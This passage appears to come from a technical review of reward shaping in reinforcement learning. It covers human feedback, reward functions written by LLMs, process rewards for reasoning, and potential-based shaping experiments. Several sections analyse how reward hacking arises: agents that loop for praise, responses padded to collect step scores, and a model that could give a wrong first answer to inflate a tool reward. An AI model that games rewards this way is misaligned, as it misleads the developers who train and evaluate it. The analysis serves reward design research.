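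Knox and Stone also tested a grid with a pit closer to the start than the goal. In the episodic version, robots with the weaker planner reached the goal ten times more often than robots with the nearly optimal one (p = 0.04, with 14 and 16 trainers). They suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits.

### Reinforcement or communication

Positive circuits are a problem only if the learner treats feedback as something to collect. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked whether people expect learners to do that. A learner could instead treat feedback as a message about whether an action was right. It would then consider many possible target behaviours and raise the probability of those that fit the feedback. Once it knows that an action is right, further praise gives it no reason to go back and repeat the action.

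In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single moves by virtual dogs, which had to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. Feedback options ranged from a mild shock to treats. For 36 of the 39, the feedback on a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden had a positive total. In the second experiment, 37 people taught one dog that improved over eight days, whatever feedback they gave. On the last day the dog walked the loop, and the feedback from 24 of the 37 had a positive total.

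In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) reanalysed these data and ran three studies of live training with 180 people each. Some people taught a learner that treated feedback as a message, and others taught one that maximised it as reward. In all three studies, teachers got both kinds of learner to stay on the path. They were much less likely to get the reward maximisers to the house, because those learners tended to keep collecting praise along the way. Simulated teachers that rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes succeeded with every type of learner, so the task was teachable.

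The teachers reduced their praise for intermediate steps no more when the learner was exploiting it than when it wasn't. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use feedback to communicate, though some teachers may have seen the looping without realising that their praise was causing it. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* makes the communication account more plausible, because it reports that people expected harmless punishments that carried a message to work as well as harmful ones. Under either explanation, the feedback people naturally give is a poor reward for a learner to maximise.

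In the 2019 paper's first experiment, 16 of the 39 people approved of any move onto the path, even away from the house. If every such move earns 1, walking back and forth earns as much as repeatedly finishing, so making the task continue no longer gives the agent a reason to finish.

### Feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

Perhaps trainers judge an action against what the agent usually does. The corresponding quantity is the advantage,

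A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

which is positive if action a is better than following the current policy π, and negative if it is worse. MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into COACH, an algorithm from 2017 that treats human feedback as an estimate of the advantage.

The dog experiments partly support this view. In a longer version with 41 people, praise for correct intermediate steps fell as the dog improved, as expected if people compare each action with the dog's usual behaviour. But an action that the dog already takes every time has an advantage of exactly 0, and people still gave such steps about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 after seven days of perfect performance.

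If feedback did equal the advantage under the optimal policy, it would be a safe reward. By the Bellman equation, that advantage is on average the task reward plus a potential difference, with V* as the potential:

Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = E[R + γV*(s′) − V*(s)].

Terminal states have a value of 0, so this potential also meets the condition for episodic tasks. Adding λ times this feedback to R gives (1 + λ) times the task reward plus a potential difference, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The feedback is never positive, so when it is used alone, no circuit can have a positive total.

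The same algebra works for any fixed policy π, with V^π as the potential, but it can fail when the policy changes during training. Suppose the agent enters s′ under policy π₁ and leaves it under π₂. The feedback for entering s′ adds γV^π₁(s′), and the feedback for leaving it, once discounted, subtracts γV^π₂(s′). These terms cancel only if the two policies have the same value in s′. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem on changing potentials doesn't apply, because it requires both terms to use the potential at the time the agent enters s′.

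A model that stores old feedback can make the mismatch permanent. For example, two squares in a row might lead to a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.9. At first the agent waits on square 1, although it would enter the goal from square 2. Later it learns to go forward from both.

| Feedback compares the action with | Forward from square 1 | Back from square 2 | Discounted total for the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
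| The first policy | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| The improved policy | 0 | −0.19 | −0.171 |
| The first policy for the forward move, the improved one for the move back | 0.9 | −0.19 | 0.729 |

The feedback from each policy is consistent, but the mixture contains a loop with positive total feedback. An agent that maximises the mixed feedback would walk back and forth forever, even with the goal's reward of 1 added. TAMER gives recent feedback more weight, which helps only if the trainer judges the same move again.

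COACH avoids this problem by not adding up future feedback. It uses each judgement immediately to make the judged action more or less likely. If the feedback equals the action's advantage under the current policy, these adjustments raise the expected return on average. Excess praise is harmless on average if the trainer gives the same excess to every action in a state. If the trainer overpraises only some actions, the agent can still learn to prefer the wrong ones.

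### Adding feedback or using it to choose actions

Knox and Stone compared ways of combining a finished model of human feedback with a task reward. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010) tested eight methods on Mountain Car. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012) retested the four most promising on Mountain Car and also tested them on cart-pole. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both an agent without feedback and an agent that followed only the feedback model, in both total reward over the run and performance at the end.

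| Method | How it uses Ĥ | Mountain Car | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | learns from R + βĤ | won 3 of 4 | no significant effect |
| Q augmentation | uses Q + βĤ for learning and for choosing actions | won 3 of 4 | won 4 of 4 |
| Action biasing | uses Q + βĤ only for choosing actions | won 4 of 4 | won 4 of 4 |
| Control sharing | takes the action Ĥ rates highest, with probability β | won 4 of 4 | won 4 of 4 |

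Plain addition did worst. The two methods that affected only the choice of actions did best and worked over a wider range of weights. Action biasing is close to the PIES method.

The weight β in plain addition shrank after every episode, so these results are not evidence that plain addition changed the final optimum. More likely, the agent first learned values for R + βĤ and then had to correct them as β fell. The comparison covers one learning algorithm and two tasks, with models from two trainers for Mountain Car and from one trainer, an author of the paper, for cart-pole.

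One of the eight original methods turned the highest feedback predicted for any action in a state into that state's potential. It was not among the four kept for the second study. Such a potential reflects how good the best action in a state looks to the trainer, but not which action that is.

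## Scores from language models added to the task reward

A language model can do much of a human trainer's job. It can write a reward function as code, rate an agent's progress from a picture, or grade another language model's reasoning. Its scores cost less than a person's, but they add up over an episode in the same way.

### Reward functions written as code

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 a task description and asked it to write a reward function in Python. The function receives every move and can store information during an episode, so it can limit a bonus to once per episode. But it doesn't have to be a potential difference, and Wang and colleagues state that policy invariance is not guaranteed.

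One function for the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, receiving 0.02 on every step gives a discounted total of 2, twice the maximum reward for reaching the goal. Circling requires some turns, but even an agent that turns after every step forward collects about 1. Unless the function also gave a large bonus for finishing, circling was probably the optimal policy.

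Wang and colleagues call this fault reward flooding. The other common fault was misunderstanding the task's interface, such as using the wrong number for an action. To repair such faults, they let the agent train for 500 episodes, sent the results back to the language model with warnings about likely problems, and asked for a new version, up to three times. The table gives average success rates over ten runs, in percent.

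| Task | No shaping | One attempt | With repairs | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| DoorKey, 5 × 5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The generated rewards helped on tasks where an agent without shaping rarely succeeded. In the last three tasks, rewards from a single attempt did worse than no shaping. Success rates alone don't show whether those rewards changed the optimal policy or just made learning harder.

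Much of the benefit of the repairs came from describing common faults to the language model. Success was 87.6% on the larger DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor when the model was given a general list of faults but no specific warnings, compared with 68.6% and 11.5% when it was given only the numerical results. When the first request already contained the same guidance, repairs made no statistically clear difference in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks.

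The warning about reward flooding is also unreliable. It appears when the shaped reward is high and the success rate is below 20%, which can happen partway through successful learning. In a test with only three runs, removing this warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

### Model scores used as a potential

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a small model that reads images and text compares pairs of camera images and chooses the one closer to a stated goal. A second network learns a score from these choices. The program maps the score to a value between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by 0.9 to get the potential. Whenever the score changes, the program recomputes both terms of the shaping reward for all stored moves.

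The experiments compared this potential with a method that adds the learned score directly to the task reward. A simulated robot arm had to move an object, such as a window or a light switch, and earned a reward of 1 on every step that the object was in place. Each method had five training runs per task.

| Task | Correct choices by the model | Score added directly |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75% | helped about as much as the potential |
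| Top burner | 70% | interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60% | interfered with learning |
| Button press | 59% | interfered with learning |
| Window | 55% | helped about as much as the potential |

Using the scores as a potential sped up learning in all five tasks. Adding them directly to the reward worked with both the most and the least accurate choices, so accuracy alone doesn't predict when direct addition fails. Which states are scored too high presumably also matters. For example, if another position's score is more than 1 above the goal's, staying there is worth more per step than staying at the goal.

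In two further tasks, the model's choices were no better than chance, and shaping with the potential still worked slightly better than no shaping. The experimenters then replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Even when every answer was wrong, agents learned the task after a slow start and eventually did better than agents without shaping, perhaps because they explored more.

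Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) proposed a potential that depends on a plan in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. A language model lists subgoals and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to the current one. The potential Φ(s, g) of state s under subgoal g is this rating times a constant c. Hounwanou et al. claim that the shaping never changes which policies are optimal, however wrong the ratings are.

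Their formula doesn't support this claim. The shaping reward is

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g),

which uses the old subgoal g in both terms. If the move completes g, the next move subtracts the potential of s′ under the new subgoal g′. The two terms for s′ then don't cancel, and the agent keeps

γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)].

This is usually positive because the agent has just finished g and barely started g′. The proof assumes that changing the subgoal makes no difference.

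In the four-state task, suppose the plan is to enter C and then go to the goal. Let c be 1, and let the rating for the first subgoal be 1 in C and all other ratings be 0. Entering C earns 0.9. The subgoal then changes, so leaving C brings no penalty. The detour's return is 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629, compared with 0.9 for the straight route. The detour is optimal whenever c exceeds 0.19. Using the new subgoal in the arrival term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would prevent this.

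Language models add unnecessary subgoals. When Hounwanou and colleagues tested a planner on 20 grid tasks, its plans had eight subgoals on average, and about five matched nothing in the hand-written solutions. Many were just detailed instructions, such as turning left to face a wall.

Their numerical check could not reveal the error, because it used a three-state task in which the subgoal never changes. Two forward moves end that task with a reward of 1, and going back to the start gives a reward of −0.1. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 in every state, they report a shaped value of 0.71. This equals 0.9 + 0.81 − 1, so they left the potential of the terminal state at 1 instead of setting it to 0. This did no harm, because the task can end only in success. But compared with a terminal potential of 0, a potential of −2 would reduce the value of finishing by 1.62, making it better to move between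 the first two states forever.

Hounwanou and colleagues also trained agents on a DoorKey grid, but they switched the shaping off because rating every step would have taken too long. Their results therefore provide no evidence about how well the shaping works.

### Adding up scores for reasoning steps

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The episode ends when the response is complete. A program then gives an outcome reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers can add process rewards by having another model score each step of the reasoning.

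Adding up the step scores favours longer responses. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, the scores have a weight of 0.1, and the task has no discounting. A step with a score of 0.9 then earns 0.09, so twelve extra steps earn 1.08, more than a correct answer. A positive reward on every step has the same effect, and only a length limit stops it.

The table compares ways of combining the scores. The scorer rates the text after each step. Every step gets 0.9 except the last step of the wrong response, which gets 0.1. The prompt alone gets 0.5.

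| What the training adds to the outcome reward | Correct, 5 steps | Correct, 20 steps | Wrong, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 1.45 | 2.80 | 1.72 |
| Lowest score | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.01 |
| Changes in the score | 1.04 | 1.04 | −0.04 |
| Changes in the score, with the final score set to 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Summing the step scores gives the long wrong response a higher reward than the short correct one. If only the lowest score counts, an extra step can't raise the reward. The optimal policy can still change, though, because a response that avoids a difficult but necessary step may have a higher lowest score.

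Rewarding the change from one score to the next also removes the gain from padding. An extra step that leaves the score at 0.9 adds no reward. The changes add up to the final score minus the score for the prompt, so the model can still gain by tailoring the finished response to the scorer. Setting the final score to 0, as the condition on terminal states requires, removes this gain too.

But then the step scores add up to the same total for every response to a given prompt, so a training method that uses only the total reward of each response learns nothing from them. They can help only if the method credits individual steps.

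A length penalty can likewise be added directly to the reward or used as a potential. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict how much of a response remains. Each token receives a reward of −(1 − γ), so with l tokens left the discounted total is −(1 − γ^l). Using this penalty directly in training would favour short responses, even if they were less accurate. Using the prediction as a potential would credit tokens that bring the end closer without changing which responses are best overall. The true value at the end is 0, but the network's output is always strictly between −1 and 0, so a designer would have to set the last potential to 0. The paper leaves reinforcement learning with these predictions to future work.

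### Rewarding an agent for checking its work

*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) applies potential-based shaping to the program that controls a language-model agent, without changing the language model. At each step, a controller chooses an operation such as retrieving information, calling a tool, drafting, checking, revising or submitting.

The paper proves that shaping preserves the optimal policies in a task with a fixed maximum length and no discounting, provided that the final potential is 0. The proof correctly applies the usual cancellation and also covers potentials that depend on the step number.

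Yi and Song also show that a bonus for checking can change which policy is optimal. In their example, submitting immediately scores 1 and checking leads to a score of 0, so a bonus above 1 makes checking optimal.

The experiments used potentials of 0 and trained only on the final score, so they don't test whether shaping helps. However, the results suggest that a general bonus for checking would be of little use. Forcing a check before every submission changed the average score by between −2.3 and +0.3 percentage points across eight groups of tasks. On a set of retail customer-service tasks, the learned controller checked its work in 17% of runs, and its average score rose by 18 points. Other changes in its behaviour may have contributed to that gain.

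### Scores before and after a tool call

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. During training, a program prompts the model for its answer just before it uses this tool and again after it has considered the result. Each answer scores 1 if correct, −1 if wrong and 0 if the program can't read it. The reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first.

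Feng and colleagues compared this difference with the sum of the two scores. Under the sum, a model can raise both scores by writing an answer early in its reasoning. The model trained with the sum improved fastest at first, but its final training accuracy was lower than that of a model trained without a tool reward. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 67.5% with the sum and 72.0% with the difference. They report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much these averages would vary. The comparison does not test padding, because both rewards use exactly two scores.

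The difference between the final and first scores is only part of a potential-based reward. The model's own reasoning determines its first answer, so the first score isn't fixed like the potential of a starting state. The final score isn't set to 0 either. A model can therefore gain by giving a wrong answer first and correcting it later.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and the reward is the final answer's score plus 0.15 times the difference between the final and first answers' scores. One policy chooses an answer before the tool call, keeps it, and is correct 95% of the time. Its average final score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and its average difference is 0, so its average reward is 0.9. Another policy always gives a wrong answer first and gives a correct one at the end 85% of the time. Its average final score is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 and its average difference is 0.7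 + 1 = 1.7, so its average reward is 0.7 + 0.15 × 1.7 = 0.955. The less accurate policy therefore gets the higher average reward.

Feng and colleagues prove that raising both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them, but their proof doesn't cover lowering only the first score. The reported accuracy gives no sign that the model learned to do this.

### What group normalisation changes

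Feng and colleagues cite the 1999 theorem in support of rewarding differences but acknowledge that its exact guarantee doesn't carry over to their training method. One reason is the group normalisation in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), on which their method builds. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to each prompt. The algorithm computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response.

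Subtracting the average doesn't change which response is best. Dividing by the standard deviation can make small differences important, especially when a method normalises two rewards separately. *TACO* normalises the outcome reward and the tool reward separately, then adds them with weights of 1 and 0.15.

Suppose all eight responses in a group have the right format and end with the correct answer, but one gave a wrong answer before the tool call. All the outcome advantages are 0. The tool reward is 2 for that response and 0 for the others, which gives advantages of about 2.65 and −0.38. Training therefore favours the response that first gave a wrong answer. The advantages would be the same if the tool reward were 0.002, so scaling the reward down before normalisation doesn't reduce its effect.

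Feng and colleagues also set the tool reward to zero when it is negative, so only the outcome reward penalises harmful tool calls. Dropping the negative terms is another departure from the theorem. Responses in their experiments almost always contained a single tool call, so the policy had little opportunity to collect the positive terms repeatedly.

An algorithm that adds the rewards before normalising the total causes less distortion. In a large group, dividing by the standard deviation changes only how much each prompt counts in training. That can still matter when the model can't do equally well on all prompts.

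### Rewarding good reasoning only when the answer is correct

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, combine outcome and process rewards by multiplication:

r = correct × (1 − α + α × quality).

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, quality is a score between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A correct response earns between 0.8 and 1, and a wrong one earns 0 whatever its quality score. The quality score comes from a model trained on about 103,000 pairs of responses. Both responses in each pair were correct, and another language model judged which was better organised, more efficient and more soundly argued.

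Zhang and colleagues claim that this reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the outcome reward alone. A simple example contradicts them. A policy that is correct 90% of the time with a quality of 0.1 earns

0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.738.

A policy that is correct 85% of the time with a quality of 0.9 earns

0.85 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.833.

If these are the only two policies the model can learn, the combined reward favours the less accurate one.

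The possible loss of accuracy is limited, by the same argument as for any bounded bonus. If the best accuracy is p, the policy with the highest combined reward must be correct at least (1 − α)p of the time. With α = 0.2 and a best accuracy of 90%, accuracy could fall as low as 72%.

The proof in the paper's appendix defines the potential of an unfinished response as its quality score if the final answer will be correct, and 0 otherwise. If the prompt has a potential of 0 and there is no discounting, the shaping rewards for a correct response add up to the quality score of the finished text. The entire quality bonus is therefore the potential at the end of the response, which has to be 0 for the theorem to apply. The quality score would then have no effect on the normalised reward.

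The potential also depends on whether the answer will be correct, which is not part of the state while the model is still writing. The last part of the proof repeats the 1999 argument without addressing either problem.

The combined reward can't lower the best accuracy if three conditions hold:

- the model can produce a correct answer to every prompt;
- the checker always gives the same result for the same response;
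- the policy is unrestricted, so the model can choose the best response to each prompt without affecting the others.

Under these conditions, an optimal policy always answers correctly, because every correct response earns at least 0.8 and every wrong one earns 0. But the set of optimal policies shrinks. Suppose a prompt has two correct responses, with qualities of 0.1 and 0.9. The outcome reward makes both optimal, along with any random choice between them. The combined reward gives them 0.82 and 0.98, so only the second remains optimal. The combined reward therefore lacks policy invariance, though a designer may well want this preference.

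Real language models don't meet these conditions. They can't solve every problem, and one network has to handle all prompts. If a model can't tell which of its possible answers is correct, choosing a style of reasoning also means choosing a probability of being right, as in the example with 90% and 85%.

Group normalisation can also give quality more influence than its weight α. If every response in a group is correct, half with a quality of 0.5 and half with 0.6, their rewards are 0.90 and 0.92, which normalise to advantages of −1 and 1. The outcome reward alone gives the same advantages when half the responses are wrong and half are correct.

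Accuracy rose in the experiments despite the flaw in the proof. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and its first two columns cover science and general reasoning.

| Model | Science, outcome only | Science, with quality | Maths, outcome only | Maths, with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.9 | 31.1 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 27.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 24.2 |

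The quality score may have helped because it tends to be higher for correct answers, even though its training data contained only correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues used it to choose the best of 16 responses to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B rose from 44.7% to 64.0%. Better reasoning and better accuracy mostly went together in these tests, so there was rarely a trade-off between them.

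## Signals that keep the optimum but mislead the learner

A shaping reward can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still distort the rough estimates an agent acts on while learning. This matters because training usually stops before the agent is certain to have found that policy.

### A potential as a starting guess

Wiewiora worked out the exact effect of potential-based shaping on Q-learning with a table, where the agent stores one estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the agent shifts Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Wiewiora compared a learner that starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives shaping rewards based on the potential Φ with one that starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping rewards. If both experience the same moves, their estimates always change by the same amounts.

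The proof is by induction. At the start, neither learner has changed anything. Suppose all changes have been equal so far, and write Δ(s, a) for the total change in an estimate. The error that drives the shaped learner's next update is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a),

and for the unshaped learner it is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a).

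Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so we can move it outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions identical. As before, the potential must be 0 at terminal states.

The learners also behave identically if they choose actions based only on the differences between their estimates in a state. The usual rules meet this condition: always taking the action with the highest estimate, doing so except for occasional random actions, or choosing with probabilities that grow exponentially with the estimates.

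A bad potential therefore does the same harm as a bad starting guess. In the four-state task, let M have a potential of −0.5 and every other state 0. All estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. When the agent first goes from S to M, the shaping reward of −0.45 lowers its estimate for that move to −0.45. It then enters the goal and learns that M is valuable, but the estimate for going from S to M stays at −0.45 until the agent makes that move again. In the next episode, the agent prefers C because its estimate is still 0, and moving between S and C keeps it at 0. The route through M is still optimal, but an agent that never explores will not take it again. If the agent acts at random 5% of the time, it goes to M on 2.5% of its visits to S, and one such move corrects the estimate to 0.9.

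In a longer task, where the goal lay behind ten such choices in a row and the agent turned back after any other choice, an attempt would succeed with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. Wiewiora warns that if the starting estimates are too low, the time to the first success can grow exponentially with the size of the task. High starting estimates avoid this in deterministic tasks, because the agent lowers its estimates for the actions it has tried and then tries others.

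### Shifting every potential by a constant

Adding the same constant to all potentials leaves the agent's preferences between states unchanged, but it changes the starting guess. Müller and Kudenko derived when this matters. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update after a shaped reward R′ has the target R′ + γQ₀. The estimate rises only if

R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Ideally, actions that raise the potential should pass this test and actions that lower it should fail.

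Even the ideal potential V* can guide the learner poorly. Its shaped reward is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. With γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of 1, the threshold is 0.05. No action's reward exceeds it, so the agent abandons the best action after one try and tries the others. With starting estimates of −1, the threshold is −0.05. Far from the goal, even a step in the wrong direction has a reward above that, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first. On a 25 × 25 grid, agents that started at 1 or −1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps, while agents that started at 0 learned quickly.

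To fix this, Müller and Kudenko add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, which adds b to every reward except one that ends the episode. If the task normally gives a reward of r per step, setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r makes the test depend only on the shaping reward. They tried different values of b on a grid task, using a table of estimates, and on two control tasks, using neural networks.

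| Task | Usual reward per step | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, reward only at the goal | 0 | for starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, only b = −0.05, 0 and 0.05 respectively converged within 250,000 steps |
| Cart-pole | 1 | with b at or below 0, agents learned faster than without shaping; with b above 0, they scored close to zero |
| Mountain Car | −1 | only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 did best |

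The failure on cart-pole probably comes from the shaping reward on the last step of an episode. With γ = 0.99, setting b = 1 lowers every non-terminal potential by 100, while the potential after a fall stays at 0. Dropping the pole therefore gives an extra reward of 100 at once. An agent that keeps balancing gets an extra 1 per step, which adds up to the same discounted total, so the optimal policy doesn't change. But a new agent has no estimate of those later rewards, so dropping the pole looks far better to it. In Mountain Car, the agent can end an episode early only by reaching the flag, so the same immediate reward encourages the right behaviour.

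For this reason, Bahrpeyma advises against calling the change in episodic tasks a uniform shift, and suggests tuning a potential's offset and scale like any other training setting.

### Straight-line and shortest-path potentials

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice of potential matters when every version satisfies the theorem's conditions. They used the grid crossed by lava and another crossed by an ordinary wall with a single gap. The agent had no memory and saw only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around it. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training for ten runs, with the number of runs that never learned in parentheses.

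| Obstacle and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

On the lava grid, unshaped agents mostly failed because they couldn't find the gap, and the shortest-path potential led them through it. On the wall grid with the smaller view, shaping had little room to improve results. The straight-line potential slowed learning there (p = 0.002), and three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, although it always pointed along a route that works. Its average drop is not statistically significant because the other seven runs did well.

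The three failed agents walked in loops until the time limit. Both potentials are negative, so standing still gives a small shaping reward on every step. Without discounting, the failed agents' timed-out episodes collected total rewards of 2.51 to 2.77, while episodes that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. Discounting removes this advantage, but the learning algorithm uses short stretches of experience and rescaled rewards, so it might still favour the loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by raising the potential by 1, which turns the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so that reward can't be the whole explanation, and the cause is still unknown.

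They also tried a plain bonus that rewarded progress in straight-line distance and never penalized moving away. None of the 20 runs learned, and these agents looped too. But stepping back and forth under this bonus earns up to about 2.0, roughly as much as walking to the goal, so the optimum may well have changed in this case, even though the looping looks the same.

The same thing happens with other learners. In the *RECREG* (2026) experiments on obeying safety rules, two kinds of potential-based shaping made one algorithm settle on the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

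### A small penalty that stops exploration

Malegaonkar and colleagues changed only the task's reward and observed how exploration changed. In their MysteryPath task, an invisible path leads across a grid to a visible goal, and a step off the path sends the agent back to the start. Each episode has a new path and lasts at most 128 steps. The path stays the same within an episode, so an agent can find it by trial and error if it remembers where it stepped off.

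They trained five neural networks with memory and one without, and compared four rewards:

- sparse: 1 for reaching the goal;
- penalty: the same, minus 1/128 for each step off the path;
- distractor: the sparse reward, plus 0.1/128 for each return to a familiar square;
- aligned: 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.

Each combination had ten training runs of 20 million steps, with γ = 0.995. The table gives success rates near the end of training, without a bonus and with the episodic bonus E3B.

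| Network | Sparse | + E3B | Penalty | + E3B | Distractor | + E3B | Aligned | + E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
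| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With the penalty, no network learned the task. The agents stopped falling, but they moved at random among squares they had already found to be safe until time ran out. They never reached the goal in 20 million steps, so they had no success to learn from.

Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged because falls are avoidable. That is strictly true only for an agent that already knows the path. An agent that has to find the path will sometimes fall, so the penalty could change which search strategy is best. But the penalty did not make staying put optimal. In a closer look at the penalty runs, GatedDeltaNet agents with E3B reached the goal in 63% of episodes and fell seven times per episode. Even if every success came on the last step, their return under the penalised reward would be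 at least 0.63 × 0.53 − 7/128, or about 0.28, compared with 0 for an agent that stays on safe squares.

The same check works for the distractor. An agent that only revisits familiar squares can collect at most 0.156, however long it continues. RetNet's success rate of 0.55 with E3B yields at least 0.29.

The bonus helped the agents recover, though not simply because it was larger than the penalty. E3B averaged about 2.6 times the penalty per step, but a second bonus, NovelD, averaged only 0.3 times as much and still brought GatedDeltaNet back to 0.59. With either bonus, the agents examined reached the goal for the first time within 10,000 steps.

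A similar penalty did much less damage in another task, where the agent has to remember an object and choose the matching one at a junction. The reason may be that a guess at the junction is right half the time, so the agent soon discovers the reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues suggest instead that the agent has nowhere to avoid the penalty in this task, but that seems less likely because their appendix describes an action that lets the agent wait without being penalized.

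Under the aligned reward, E3B lowered success by 0.08 to 0.14 in four of the five networks with memory and barely changed it in GatedDeltaNet. NovelD was mostly harmless and raised GatedDeltaNet's success from 0.67 to 0.82. It is unclear from these results whether E3B changed the optimum or disturbed learning. In the sparse and penalty runs, E3B added about 0.02 per step, a discounted total of about 1.9 over 128 steps. Reaching the goal ends the episode and gives a reward of 1 in the sparse version, so a bonus of this size could make avoiding the goal more rewarding than reaching it. Tripling the weight on E3B under the sparse reward cut success to zero in two test runs.

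### Direct and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot

Most evidence on potential-based shaping comes from small grids, but Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested it on a simulated humanoid robot in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained the robot to run at a commanded speed and turning rate, and scored its posture, body height and leg position. Direct shaping added these scores to the reward at every time step, while potential-based shaping rewarded only changes in them.

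Over ten runs each, agents trained with potential-based shaping, direct shaping and no shaping reached similar returns on the unshaped reward. Potential-based shaping did slightly better and learned slightly faster. Its main advantage was consistency, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 without shaping. The unshaped agents ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected this.

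The direct scores influenced the final behaviour more than the potential-based ones. The height score favoured 0.60 metres, and the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres with direct shaping but 0.639 with potential-based shaping. When Jeon and colleagues varied each weight from a tenth to ten times its normal value, large direct weights made the robot give up task performance to raise the scores. Rewarding an upright posture harmed performance most, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based version was much less sensitive to the weights.

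However, this version did not strictly preserve the optimum. Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping formula, because including it made learning unstable, but trained with γ = 0.99. This mismatch adds a plain bonus of 1% of each score per step. With the weights they used, the added bonus was between a hundredth and a five-hundredth of the direct bonuses. Even at ten times the normal weight, it was no more than a tenth of the normal direct bonus. The comparison therefore still favours potential-like rewards, though the theorem doesn't cover it.

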